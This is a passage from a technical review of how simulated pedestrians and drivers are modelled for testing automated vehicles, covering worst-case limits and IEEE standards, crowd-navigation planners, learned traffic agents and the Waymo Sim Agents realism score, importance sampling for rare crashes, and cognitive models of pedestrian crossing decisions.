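*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*ₓ² / 2*B*

The rear car's speed is *v*ᵣ and the front car's is *v*ₓ. The formula covers the case where the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, *B*, while the rear car keeps accelerating at a rate *a* for a reaction time *ρ* and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

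Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 4 m/s². If the test assumes the front car can brake at up to 10 m/s², the gap must be 45 metres. If it assumes a limit of 6 m/s², 32 metres is enough. A car that keeps a 40-metre gap therefore passes with the 6 m/s² limit but fails with the 10 m/s² limit. The "responsibility" in the name refers to the idea that a car which follows the rules will not cause a crash, though it may still be in one if another driver exceeds the assumed limits.

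The standards body IEEE extended this approach to more situations in IEEE 2846-2022. The standard specifies the reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users that developers must consider. An overview by IEEE (2022), written shortly before the standard was published, defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Merely possible behaviour therefore doesn't qualify, and someone has to judge how rare behaviour must be to be excluded.

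The standard covers a set of common scenarios and lists the quantities that need a limit in each. For a pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross, including against the signal, the overview gives as examples the pedestrian's top speed, how quickly they can change direction and how long they take to respond. At a junction where something blocks the view, the list also includes how quickly a hidden pedestrian can accelerate forwards and sideways.

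The standard leaves developers to choose the numbers. IEEE's working group also excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope, and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A company could therefore follow the standard and still build a car that often fails to detect pedestrians.

Two later documents fill some of the gaps. The recommended practice IEEE 3321-2024, which IEEE (2025) approved in December 2024 and published the following April, explains how to choose values for the limits, update them as a scene develops and check that they were sensible. Updating could matter a lot at a kerb, where a child chasing a ball calls for a higher assumed top speed than a man with a walking stick. The amendment, 2846a-2025, adds scenarios with lane changes and further types of road user. The approved draft was on sale by May 2026.

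### The freezing robot problem

A robot that must avoid everything people might do can run out of places to go. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe how this *freezing robot problem* arises in crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planning program classes every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

Trautman and Krause think uncertainty has little to do with the problem, although it seems an obvious cause because the predicted positions of each person spread out over time until they fill the available space. They suppose that the robot knows everyone's future path exactly. No planner that is unsure of the future can do better on average than one with this knowledge. Yet in a dense crowd, even the exact paths may leave no gap wide enough for the robot, so better predictions cannot solve the problem. Trautman and Patel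 repeat this argument in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*.

People get through such crowds because others move aside a little. Predicting everyone's path as if the robot were not there ignores this. Assuming that everyone will give way would be just as wrong, and would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. Trautman and his co-authors instead predict the movements of the robot and the crowd together, with each making some room for the others.

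In trials among real crowds, a planner without this cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, and the cooperative planner in 19% of 108. Neither planner worked when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* also reports that a simpler planner, of a kind common in robotic tour guides, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

The trials do not directly measure the harm done by worst-case assumptions, because the non-cooperative planner used ordinary predictions. But they undermine the idea that a robot designed to rely on no help from people is at least safe. A worst-case planner is designed around an even more pessimistic assumption, that every person is an opponent.

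### Relaxing the limits for people who behave as expected

Defenders of worst-case methods reply that the limits need not stay fixed. Tian and colleagues still use a game in which the person tries to cause a collision, but they let the robot rule out human actions that seem very unlikely. If the person starts to behave unexpectedly, the robot considers those actions again.

Their robot is a car that shares the road with one human driver. It models the driver as noise-rational and as either a *follower*, who adjusts to the robot's plan, for instance by slowing to let it merge, or a *leader*, who chooses a path and expects the robot to adjust. The robot estimates the role and *β* from the driver's recent movements, and again uses *β* as a measure of how far to trust the model. It then discards the driver's possible paths with an estimated probability of 0.001 or less. It takes the extremes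 of acceleration and steering from the remaining paths and uses the backward reachable set for those limits.

The researchers compared this adjustable monitor with one that always allowed every physically possible action. They simulated a merge at a roundabout and a lane change on a motorway, with 20 encounters for each combination of driver and monitor. The table shows the percentage of time steps in which each monitor overrode the planner.

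| Simulated driver | Roundabout, fixed | Roundabout, adjustable | Motorway, fixed | Motorway, adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3% | 4.7% | 28.3% | 9.2% |
| Behaves as modelled, with errors | 29.8% | 7.3% | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| Distracted, never adjusts the controls | 42.1% | 41.7% | 64.8% | 62.3% |

There were no collisions under either monitor. With cooperative drivers, the adjustable monitor intervened far less than the fixed one, and with the distracted driver it was almost as cautious.

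The team then removed the estimate of *β*. The robot still inferred whether the driver was leading or following, but it always assumed that one of the two was true. At the roundabout, it collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters. The monitor had ruled out actions that the driver went on to take, and it intervened in only 11.3% of time steps. Another variant kept the estimate of *β* but assumed that people ignore the robot. This version never collided, but even with a cooperative driver its monitor intervened in 24.7% of time steps, about as often as the fixed monitor.

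These were simulated drivers, and the cooperative ones followed the same kind of model the robot used to predict them. Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. They calculated the smallest unsafe set their method could produce, using only the range of acceleration and steering the other driver was about to use. Real drivers were less cautious than even this set would require. They often enter situations where another driver could force a crash, and they trust that driver not to.

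Fixed limits avoid two weaknesses that the adjustable monitor shares with the drone in Fisac and colleagues' tests. The monitor's cut-off of 0.001 relies on noise-rational estimates of rare behaviour, and its limits widen only after the person does something unexpected.

Nakamura and Bansal's simulations show how much an early warning can help. Their car approaches a junction at 21 m/s (76 km/h) while another driver begins a U-turn from the far lane. A neural network predicts that the other car will stay still or creep forward. When the researchers widen the forward reachable set as the predictions fail, their car detects the danger 52 metres before the stop line and brakes at a moderate 4.2 m/s². Without the widening, it detects the danger at 10 metres, brakes as hard as it can and still crashes.

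The result was similar when the other driver ran a stop sign. But the researchers had tuned a key setting by hand to give safe results in these same two scenes, so the simulations don't show how well the method would work in others. A car making a slow U-turn also gives several seconds' notice, whereas the limit has to be right in advance for someone who runs from the kerb without warning.

### Who sets the limit, and on what evidence

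IEEE's overview collects pedestrian speeds from earlier research. In one laboratory study, the highest speeds were 1.8 m/s for walking and 4.0 m/s for jogging. Jaywalkers at junctions reached 4.6 m/s in one source. The list also gives 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed.

The choice between these figures can determine whether a car passes a test. Suppose a woman stands 4 metres from the path of a car 4.5 metres long, which is travelling at 30 km/h and begins braking half a second after she sets off towards the road. If the car is more than 9.1 metres away when she sets off, it can stop in time. If it is closer, it has to get past before she arrives. Getting past takes at most 1.6 seconds, so she can be in its way only if she moves faster than about 2.4 m/s. A car that does not slow down in advance therefore passes if the test limits her speed to 1.8 m/s,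 and fails if the limit is 4.0, 4.6 or 12.4 m/s.

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to obtain such limits from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. They took the highest value of each quantity as its limit. Among 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, the top speed was 8.24 m/s, or about 30 km/h. This is a sensible first attempt, but a maximum depends on a single case, which could be a sprinting student or a tracking error, and more video could raise it but never lower it. They had only three cases of pedestrians walking along the road ahead of a car, and they concede that the resulting limit may not be representative. They could not set a limit for response time because the recordings lacked the necessary information.

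If a test assumed that pedestrians could move as fast as the fastest person ever recorded, cars would have to crawl past every pavement, but a limit based on ordinary walking would fail to account for children who run. Evidence can show how many people exceed a given speed, but somebody still has to decide how many of them the test can leave out.

At present, the industry mostly decides what worst case a car must be ready for. The status report by IEEE (2026) lists eight companies with active votes in the working group behind the standard: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attend as observers. These companies have much of the relevant data and expertise, but a strict limit would also mean slower cars and longer journeys for several of them. The standard leaves the numbers open, so each developer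 can choose the top pedestrian speed its own car must be ready for. A regulator who thinks 1.8 m/s is too low will need recordings of how people actually cross the road.

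## The view that simulated people should copy recorded behaviour

A long enough recording of a busy crossing contains careful people, people in a hurry and people who misjudge a car's speed, in their real proportions. A tester who copies this mixture into a simulator doesn't need to explain why people make mistakes, choose a value for *β* or decide how fast a pedestrian might run. A *fitted model* is a human model learned from recordings or tuned to match them.

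Copying real behaviour also lets a tester estimate how often a car will crash and compare that rate with the record of human drivers. A worst-case test cannot produce this estimate, because it ignores how often the worst case happens. Yan (2023), in *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the simulated traffic must therefore match real traffic statistically, in rare and dangerous events as well as in ordinary driving. For example, if simulated drivers leave slightly more room than real ones when they enter a roundabout, the test will underestimate the risk of a crash there.

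### Replay, equations and learned traffic

The most direct way to copy behaviour is log replay, which Yan calls the most widely used method in the industry. A company replays a dangerous encounter recorded on the road to see whether a new version of its software handles it better. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, write that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real ones once the tested car behaves differently from the recording. They may drive into the back of a car that has slowed down. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, therefore count the collisions that the tested car caused separately from the rest.

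The *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM) produces drivers who react. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to study traffic jams on German motorways, and simulators still use it for background traffic. It calculates a driver's acceleration from two equations:

acceleration = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*g*/*s*)²]

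*g* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

The driver is travelling at speed *v* and wants to travel at *v*₀. The gap to the vehicle in front is *s*, and the driver wants a gap of *g*. It is the sum of a minimum distance *s*₀, the distance covered in a time *T*, and an extra amount that grows with Δ*v*, the speed at which the driver is approaching the vehicle in front. The driver's maximum acceleration is *a*, and the comfortable braking rate is *b*.

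Suppose a driver who wants to travel at 15 m/s is following another car, and both cars are moving at 10 m/s. If *s*₀ is 2 metres, *T* is 1.5 seconds and *a* is 1 m/s², the desired gap is 17 metres. At an actual gap of 34 metres the driver accelerates at 0.55 m/s², and at 17 metres the driver decelerates at 0.2 m/s².

These equations cover only the driver's own car and the vehicle directly ahead, so the modelled driver does not react to a pedestrian at the kerb or a car in the next lane that is about to cut in. The model also avoids collisions by design. A tested car that brakes hard for no reason is therefore unlikely to be hit from behind, although a real driver following it might have been looking at a phone. Montali and colleagues call modelled drivers like this "overly accommodating".

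Tuning the model's parameters to recordings has limited benefit because, as Yan points out, there are only six. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, simulated traffic with versions of the model that others had tuned to recordings from Virginia and Shanghai. They judged the resulting speeds and gaps clearly unnatural, though they did not have the original recordings for a direct comparison.

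Learned traffic agents replace the equations with a neural network that predicts the next movement of every road user, including pedestrians and cyclists. *MDG* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two main approaches. The first, an *autoregressive* program, generates movement one step at a time, much as a language model generates text. The developers divide movement into a fixed list of short moves. The network receives the map, the traffic lights and everyone's recent positions, and assigns a probability to each possible next move. Training raises the probability of the move the real person made. In a simulation, the program draws a move for each road user from these probabilities, updates the scene and repeats.

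Developers train a *diffusion* program by adding random noise to recorded paths and teaching the network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into plausible paths for everyone in the scene. This is usually slow because it takes many rounds of noise removal. MDG gives each road user and each moment its own noise level, and needs only one or a few rounds.

Small errors accumulate in both approaches. A simulated cyclist who drifts too close to the kerb is soon in a position that few recorded cyclists were in, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. Many developers therefore add a second stage of training in closed loop, where the network's predictions affect its later inputs.

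The agents are improving quickly but still crash far too often. *AutoWorld* (2026) describes a program with a collision rate of 8.1%, compared with 23.9% for the next-best method, on scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings with its own simulator. Real drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles.

### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

The best-known measure of realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that Waymo started in 2023. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and submit 32 simulated versions of the next 8 seconds. The organisers then estimate how probable the recorded continuation was, given those 32 versions.

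The organisers score nine measurements. Four describe movement (speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision and whether a collision occurred) and two concern the road (distance to its edge and whether the road user left it). For each road user, the organisers make a histogram of the simulated values and look up the probability of the recorded value. If a cyclist really rode at 5 m/s, the entrant scores well for speed when most of the simulated versions rode at about that speed, and close to zero when none did. The overall score is a weighted average, and in 2023 collisions and road departures each counted double.

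Even a perfect copy of the recording scored only 0.722 in 2023, because the histogram pools all the moments in the 8 seconds. If a car spends half that time at one speed and half at another, a perfect copy gives each speed a probability of only one half. Montali and colleagues report a best entry of 0.645. The organisers have since changed the weights and added a measure of traffic-light violations, so newer scores cannot be compared with these. The leading programs of 2026 are almost level, with 0.7865 for *AutoWorld*, 0.7857 for *RLFTSim* (2026) and 0.7855 for SMART-R1. RLFTSim achieved its score partly by using the realism score itself as the reward in training.

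Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, argues that a higher score need not mean more human-like driving. Collisions and road departures now make up half of the score, and the organisers record only whether each happened at least once in a simulated version. Cornelisse took perfect copies of collision-free recordings, which scored 0.82, and added false collisions. Adding a single collision to each of the 32 copies lowered the score to 0.57, while adding collisions at every moment of just one copy barely changed the original score. The score also doesn't depend on when things happen, although timing is most of what matters when a driver and a pedestrian have to decide who goes first.

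Errors in the data make this worse. Cornelisse checked recorded paths in 5,000 scenes from Waymo's dataset and found that 4.2% included a collision and 16.3% left the road. The dataset shows ordinary driving, so nearly all of these collisions must be labelling errors, such as a box drawn slightly too large around a parked car. A simulated driver that copied every recorded path but never collided or left the road would score only 0.72 and rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

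This last result partly reflects a difference in purpose. Cornelisse is mainly interested in scoring driving software, for which never crashing is an excellent result, but it makes a simulated human unrealistic. Montali and colleagues make this point about entrants who filtered out collisions, since real traffic includes distracted drivers and a bad car should sometimes collide with them. However, a program that learns to reproduce labelling errors has not learned how distracted people drive.

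Cornelisse and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a driving program can score higher for realism and still crash more often. They trained a program by having copies of it drive among one another for the equivalent of about 60 years, with a penalty for straying too far from a model of 30 minutes of human driving. It scored 0.725 for realism and caused a collision in 0.7% of tests against replayed traffic. A program trained on Waymo's entire training set scored 0.755 but caused a collision in 1.6%. When the second program controlled every road user, its collision rate was 6.1%, in scenes only nine seconds long. A tester who chose it for its higher realism score would be simulating road users who crash far more often than real ones.

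The score also leaves out some road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the official evaluation covers a selected group, mostly those the sensors tracked for long enough. The leading programs also offer testers little control. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) presents a program that lets testers adjust how simulated road users behave, but it scores only 0.7145.

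### Making rare crashes frequent enough to count

A *naturalistic driving environment* is simulated traffic in which people take each action about as often as they do in recordings. Feng and colleagues built one for motorways from the records of instrumented cars in Michigan. They sorted the recorded moments by situation, such as following another car at a particular speed and distance. For each situation, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. Once a second, every simulated driver picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to those counts.

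A tester could then let a car drive in this traffic and count its crashes, but crashes are so rare that this would take far too long. *Importance sampling* makes the dangerous actions more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. The tester multiplies each crash by a weight:

weight = *p*/*q*

Here *p* is the probability of the simulated behaviour in real traffic, and *q* is its probability in the altered simulation.

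Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, and the tested car hits half of those who run. The true crash rate is 5 per million encounters, so the tester would need about 10 million ordinary encounters to see 50 crashes. In the altered simulation, pedestrians run in 1 of every 10 encounters. After 1,000 encounters, about 100 people have run and the car has hit about 50. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001, so together they count as 0.005 crashes. Dividing by 1,000 encounters gives the same rate of 5 per million, from a ten-thousandth as many encounters.

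*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied this method to drivers who cut in ahead of an automated car, and reduced the test driving needed by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000. A cut-in lasts a few seconds and involves one other driver. In longer tests with many vehicles, altering everyone's behaviour removes the method's advantage, because its efficiency falls exponentially with the number of altered choices.

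Feng and colleagues therefore alter only one vehicle at a time, at critical moments. For each nearby vehicle, their program multiplies the natural frequency of each possible action by an estimate of how likely that action is to make the tested car crash, and adds up the results. It picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous actions more likely. The other vehicles continue to behave naturally. The program altered less than 2% of the actions near the tested car.

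Yan reports that estimating one simulated car's crash rate to within about 30% required 44 million test drives of 400 metres in natural traffic but only 87,400 in the altered traffic, about 500 times fewer. For a second, safer car, the figures were 141 million and 23,200, about 6,000 times fewer. The program relies on a prediction of how the tested car will react, but a poor prediction mainly lengthens testing, because the weights correct the result. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns, however, that the estimate can still be far off with very few tests.

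The method can now handle whole trips through a town. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Autoware, a free driving program, on a simulated route with junctions and roundabouts. They estimated that it would crash about 3 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Some crashes happened because Autoware took its right of way when another driver was clearly not going to stop. The test also revealed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout after another vehicle edged towards it, a situation that a tester writing scenarios by hand would probably not have thought of. Autoware's developers fixed the fault.

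The same researchers separately tested fixed scenarios, using recorded human behaviour to vary the difficulty. Autoware avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a marked crossing but failed in 26 of 33 cases where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In one of these failures, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, and the car braked too late and too gently. These results support the case for fitted models because they provide a crash rate that regulators can compare with the human one and identify faults that engineers can repair.

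### Crashes missing from the recordings

Importance sampling multiplies every crash by *p*, the natural frequency of the behaviour that caused it, so the tester has to estimate *p*. Suppose the tester uses 200,000 recorded encounters to estimate how often pedestrians run. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the recordings would contain two runners on average. But there is about a 1 in 7 chance that they contain none, and about the same chance that they contain four or more. In the first case the tester will conclude that the car never hits a runner, and in the second the estimated crash rate will be at least double the true one. Running more simulations will narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

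Even very large datasets are small by this standard. The Sim Agents Challenge uses about 574 hours of recordings. A car averaging 30 km/h would cover about 10,700 miles in that time, and at the Michigan rate it would have 0.03 crashes. Even if 20 other vehicles were always in view, the dataset should contain less than one real crash.

A network trained on such data has almost no examples of how people behave in the last second before an impact. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* that their learned drivers behaved realistically in ordinary traffic but crashed much too often. The researchers added a program that detects approaching conflicts. It usually passes the scene to a second network, which steers the vehicles out of danger, but occasionally it lets the dangerous behaviour continue. The researchers adjusted the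 probability of this until crashes were as frequent as in the real crash data.

This repair makes the simulator useful, but it also makes the crash rate partly an input. Liu and colleagues, whose simulator builds on this work, report 2.93 crashes per million miles among simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is reassuring about the calibration but is weak evidence that the network captures the causes of crashes. Yan and colleagues' simulator also matched the severity of crashes and the post-encroachment times of near misses at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor. That is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single site, and few intersections have the roadside sensors, crash videos and police reports to calibrate against.

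The way researchers use recordings can also leave out a danger. To keep the task manageable, the Sim Agents Challenge of 2023 allowed no new road users to appear during each 8-second simulation. A program could therefore get a top score without simulating a child who comes out from behind a van.

### Reactions to a different driver

More data would help with rare events, but it would not show how people respond to a car that has never been on the road. The man in the earlier example, who steps out two seconds ahead of a car, might behave differently in front of one that would not brake. Copying recorded behaviour therefore requires the assumption that an automated vehicle has a negligible effect on how the people around it behave. Yan states this assumption openly in the dissertation and adds that it needs more research.

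The assumption that people will behave as they did in recordings is reasonable for one automated car that drives much like everyone else. It is weaker for a car that stops for everybody, especially if people come to expect it to stop. Some recordings, such as Waymo's, include both manual and automated driving, but they show how people reacted to the software used at the time.

A learned agent responds when the tested car slows down, but its response to unfamiliar driving is an extrapolation, which the Sim Agents score hardly tests. Entrants simulate the automated car as well as the people around it, and get the best score when everyone, including the car, behaves as in the recording. Montali and colleagues suggest testing the simulated road users with driving software that the entrants do not control. Cornelisse would like benchmarks to measure gap acceptance, yielding and negotiation directly.

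The difficulty is greatest with pedestrians. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe nuPlan, their system for testing driving software in closed loop. In its reactive mode, other vehicles follow the IDM and adjust to the tested car. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths, because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". This choice is defensible because a bad model of a pedestrian could mislead a tester more than a replay does. But it means that the people most likely to be hurt do not react to the tested car, even in the reactive mode.

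A test of yielding can give perverse results when simulated people copy recorded behaviour. Suppose a recorded driver is 4 seconds from a crossing at 30 km/h, sees a woman at the kerb and stops for her, and she steps out after 5 seconds. In the same position, Policy A from the earlier example holds its speed and passes the crossing a second before she moves. It fails to give way, but there is no collision, and it makes better progress than the human driver.

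Now suppose the recorded driver did not stop, and the woman waited 10 seconds for a gap. Policy B slows almost to a halt for her. A real pedestrian would probably notice and cross, but the replayed woman stays at the kerb for the full 10 seconds, and the car loses time. NuPlan's closed-loop score includes progress, comfort, time to collision and at-fault collisions, but has no separate term for giving way to pedestrians. On these two recordings, the car that ignores the woman would probably outscore the one that yields to her.

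## The view that errors follow from limits of perception and movement

The pedestrians in a log replay ignore the tested car because nobody recorded how they would react to it. A *cognitive model* calculates their reactions from what people can see, how quickly they can move and what they want. Its supporters argue that much of what looks irrational at a kerb is sensible for someone who sees imprecisely, moves slowly and loses time by waiting. If they are right, a tester can predict people's mistakes even in situations that nobody has recorded.

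A pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s takes 2.9 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. Her legs start to move about a third of a second after she decides to cross, so she needs a gap of at least 3.3 seconds. If she mistakes a 3-second gap for a 4-second one and steps out, she will still be in the lane when the car arrives. Her error is dangerous, but she chose well given what she saw.

Such errors should be predictable. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people judge a car's distance from how far below the horizon it appears, and that the error in this angle is the same at every distance. For small errors, the resulting error in distance is roughly *d*²*σ*/*h*, where *d* is the distance, *σ* is the error in the angle (in radians) and *h* is the height of the person's eyes. With eyes at 1.6 metres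 and an angular error of 0.1 degrees, the typical error is 0.7 metres for a car 25 metres away and 2.7 metres for one 50 metres away. A child whose eyes are 1 metre above the ground would make errors 1.6 times as large. This prediction requires no recordings of children, but only observing children could confirm it.

### What researchers have measured at crossings

*Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions* (Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 20 people in virtual-reality headsets stood at a zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. In each trial, one car approached, starting 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away at 25 or 50 km/h, and either kept its speed or braked to a stop. The usable data cover 280 trials.

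In the analysis by Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, people accepted gaps more often when the TTA was longer (p < 0.0001 at both speeds). At equal TTA, more people crossed before the faster car, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06 at 4.6 seconds and 0.08 at 6.9 seconds). There is stronger evidence that, with the car 4.6 seconds away, people set off earlier when it was travelling faster (p = 0.00005). In the model that Pekkanen's team fitted to these trials, a car 4.6 seconds away at 25 km/h deters people about as much as a car 2.9 seconds away at 50 km/h.

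People tend to cross in front of a braking car either early, while it is still far away, or late, when it has almost stopped. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points to conflicting cues as an explanation. As the car approaches, the shrinking gap suggests more danger, but the falling speed suggests less.

Pedestrians seem to treat a low speed as a sign that the driver is yielding. When a braking car started only 2.3 seconds away, people crossed earlier if it was moving more slowly (p < 0.00015), but this effect was reversed when the car started 6.9 seconds away. They also set off sooner if the car was going to stop 8 metres from them instead of 4 (p = 0.005 at 2.3 seconds). In a separate experiment, 40 people walked between two virtual cars in a room with images projected on the walls and floor. Flashing the second car's headlights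 as it braked encouraged people to cross about as much as adding 0.94 seconds to its time to arrival.

Wang, Ebel and colleagues note that people accept shorter gaps after a long wait, and they collect other patterns from earlier studies, many of them done at real roads. People often slow down or pause at the kerb to assess the traffic. Some step out, judge the gap too short and retreat, and people who meet danger in the middle of the road may run forward or step back. On roads with several lanes, people usually cross in one go when traffic is light and lane by lane when it is heavy. For most of these findings, the review gives only the direction of the effect, so a model can reproduce them all and still be wrong about how often people run or retreat.

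### Evidence that builds up to a decision

In a *drift diffusion* model, evidence that it is safe to cross builds up noisily over time, and the pedestrian sets off when it reaches a threshold. Psychologists have mostly applied such models to laboratory tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. Pekkanen and colleagues adapted the idea to a car whose TTA keeps changing:

change in *A* per second = *s* − *αA* + noise

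Here *A* is the accumulated evidence, and *α* makes old evidence fade. The signal *s* is positive when the car seems far enough away and negative when it seems too close. The model calculates *s* by adjusting the TTA for the car's distance, its braking and any flashing headlights. In the fitted model, the signal is zero at an adjusted TTA of 1.64 seconds, and the pedestrian sets off when *A* passes 0.84.

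When a car is 4.6 seconds away at a steady 50 km/h, the signal is 1.05. Without noise, the evidence would level off at about 0.57 (the signal divided by *α*, which is 1.84), below the threshold. In some trials, noise pushes the evidence over the threshold and the pedestrian crosses early. In others, the car comes closer, the signal turns negative, and the pedestrian waits for the car to pass. Noise can occasionally push the evidence over the threshold when the car is only 2 seconds away, and the model then produces a dangerous mistake.

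This solves a problem with the noise-rational model, in which how often the simulated woman stepped out depended on how often the modeller let her decide. A drift diffusion model predicts when she decides, and testers can check that prediction against people's actual timing. Across the 14 scenarios, the average crossing times in the fitted model differed from the real ones by 0.37 seconds.

The researchers then applied the model to the 40 people who walked between two cars. They re-estimated only when a pedestrian treats the first car as gone, and added the effect of the headlights. For braking cars without flashing headlights, the average error was 0.44 seconds, about the same as for braking cars in the headset study. But the model exaggerated the effect of distance when the cars were 3 seconds apart, and its crossing times varied more than people's did. Some of its parameters also have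 correlations of up to 0.92, so different combinations fit almost equally well, and a modeller can't treat the fitted threshold as a measurement of how cautious people are.

The same kind of model works for other road users and conditions. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022) uses one to explain how drivers decide whether to turn left across oncoming traffic. *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing* (Ma, Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study people who cross while their minds are busy, and tests it against recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

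### A pedestrian who considers what the driver will do

These drift diffusion models cover only how a pedestrian responds to a car, but real pedestrians also think about the driver. Pedestrians in China interviewed for *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) said they paid particular attention to whether the driver could brake safely before the crossing.

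Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, combined drift diffusion with theories of how people perceive, plan and guess each other's intentions. Other researchers call the result COMMOTIONS, after the project that produced it. A simulated pedestrian repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The program takes a noisy reading of the car's position. A *Kalman filter*, a standard method for combining successive noisy readings, turns it into an estimate of position and speed.
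2. For each possible change in walking speed, the program projects two futures, one in which the pedestrian goes first and one in which the car does. It adds up the benefit of making progress and subtracts the cost of effort and discomfort, with later moments counting for less.
3. It estimates how likely the driver is to give way, from how the car has moved so far and from what would suit the driver if the pedestrian made that change.
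4. It weights the value of each change by these probabilities and lets the result accumulate over time.
5. The pedestrian changes speed once the accumulated value of doing so exceeds that of carrying on by a set margin.

The simulated driver follows the same steps, with an added cost for ignoring a pedestrian's priority.

Before fitting the model to data, the researchers chose five behaviours it had to reproduce. Drivers sometimes speed up to go first, and those who yield often brake harder than necessary and stop well short. Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a yielding car, slow down in front of one that isn't yielding, and often set off before a yielding car has stopped. The researchers built 36 versions of the model without noise and tried up to 100,000 combinations of settings for each. Versions that looked only half a second ahead never reproduced drivers speeding up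 or stopping short. The best versions looked further ahead and estimated how the other person would respond, and they reproduced every behaviour except pedestrians slowing down in front of a car that isn't yielding.

That hesitation appeared only when the simulated pedestrians' perception was noisy. Suppose a pedestrian needs 3.3 seconds to cross and thinks a car is 4 seconds away, with a typical error of 1 second. The chance that the gap is too short is about 24%. She is as likely to underestimate the gap as to overestimate it, but an underestimate delays her by a few seconds, while an overestimate could kill her. It therefore makes sense to slow down and keep looking. If she does cross in front of the car, it makes sense to hurry, which the simulated pedestrians also did.

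The team compared the model with 7,200 crossings by 60 people in the walk-in simulator. Only versions with both the filter and evidence accumulation produced the two waves of crossing, early and late. In another experiment, 32 pairs of people met on a shared virtual street, one in a driving simulator and the other on foot. Over 1,280 encounters, who went first depended on the car's time gap and on whether there was a zebra crossing, and the model predicted both effects well. This is good evidence, because the researchers had not used these encounters to choose or tune the model. But they did discard settings under which a simulated person got stuck and never moved again.

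*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, a study of encounters between drivers, likewise concludes that simple rational models are not enough. Markkula's team concede that people may not use the mechanisms in their model, and that a different set of rules could produce the same behaviour. This matters less to a tester than to a psychologist, unless the test moves to conditions where the two sets of rules would produce different behaviour.

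### Learning the best behaviour within human limits

COMMOTIONS required its builders to specify every step of the decision. Modellers who use the theory of *bounded optimality* assume that people behave as well as their bodies and brains allow, so they specify only the limits and the goals, and reinforcement learning finds the best behaviour.

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues applied this to the headset experiment. Their simulated pedestrian gained points for crossing safely and lost them for being hit or taking a long time. They compared versions with and without noisy vision, and with and without *looming aversion*, a dislike of objects that grow quickly in one's field of view. The table shows how far each version's average crossing times were from those of the 20 participants.

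| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.90 s |
| Noisy vision only | 1.30 s |
| Looming aversion only | 0.94 s |
| Both | 0.34 s |

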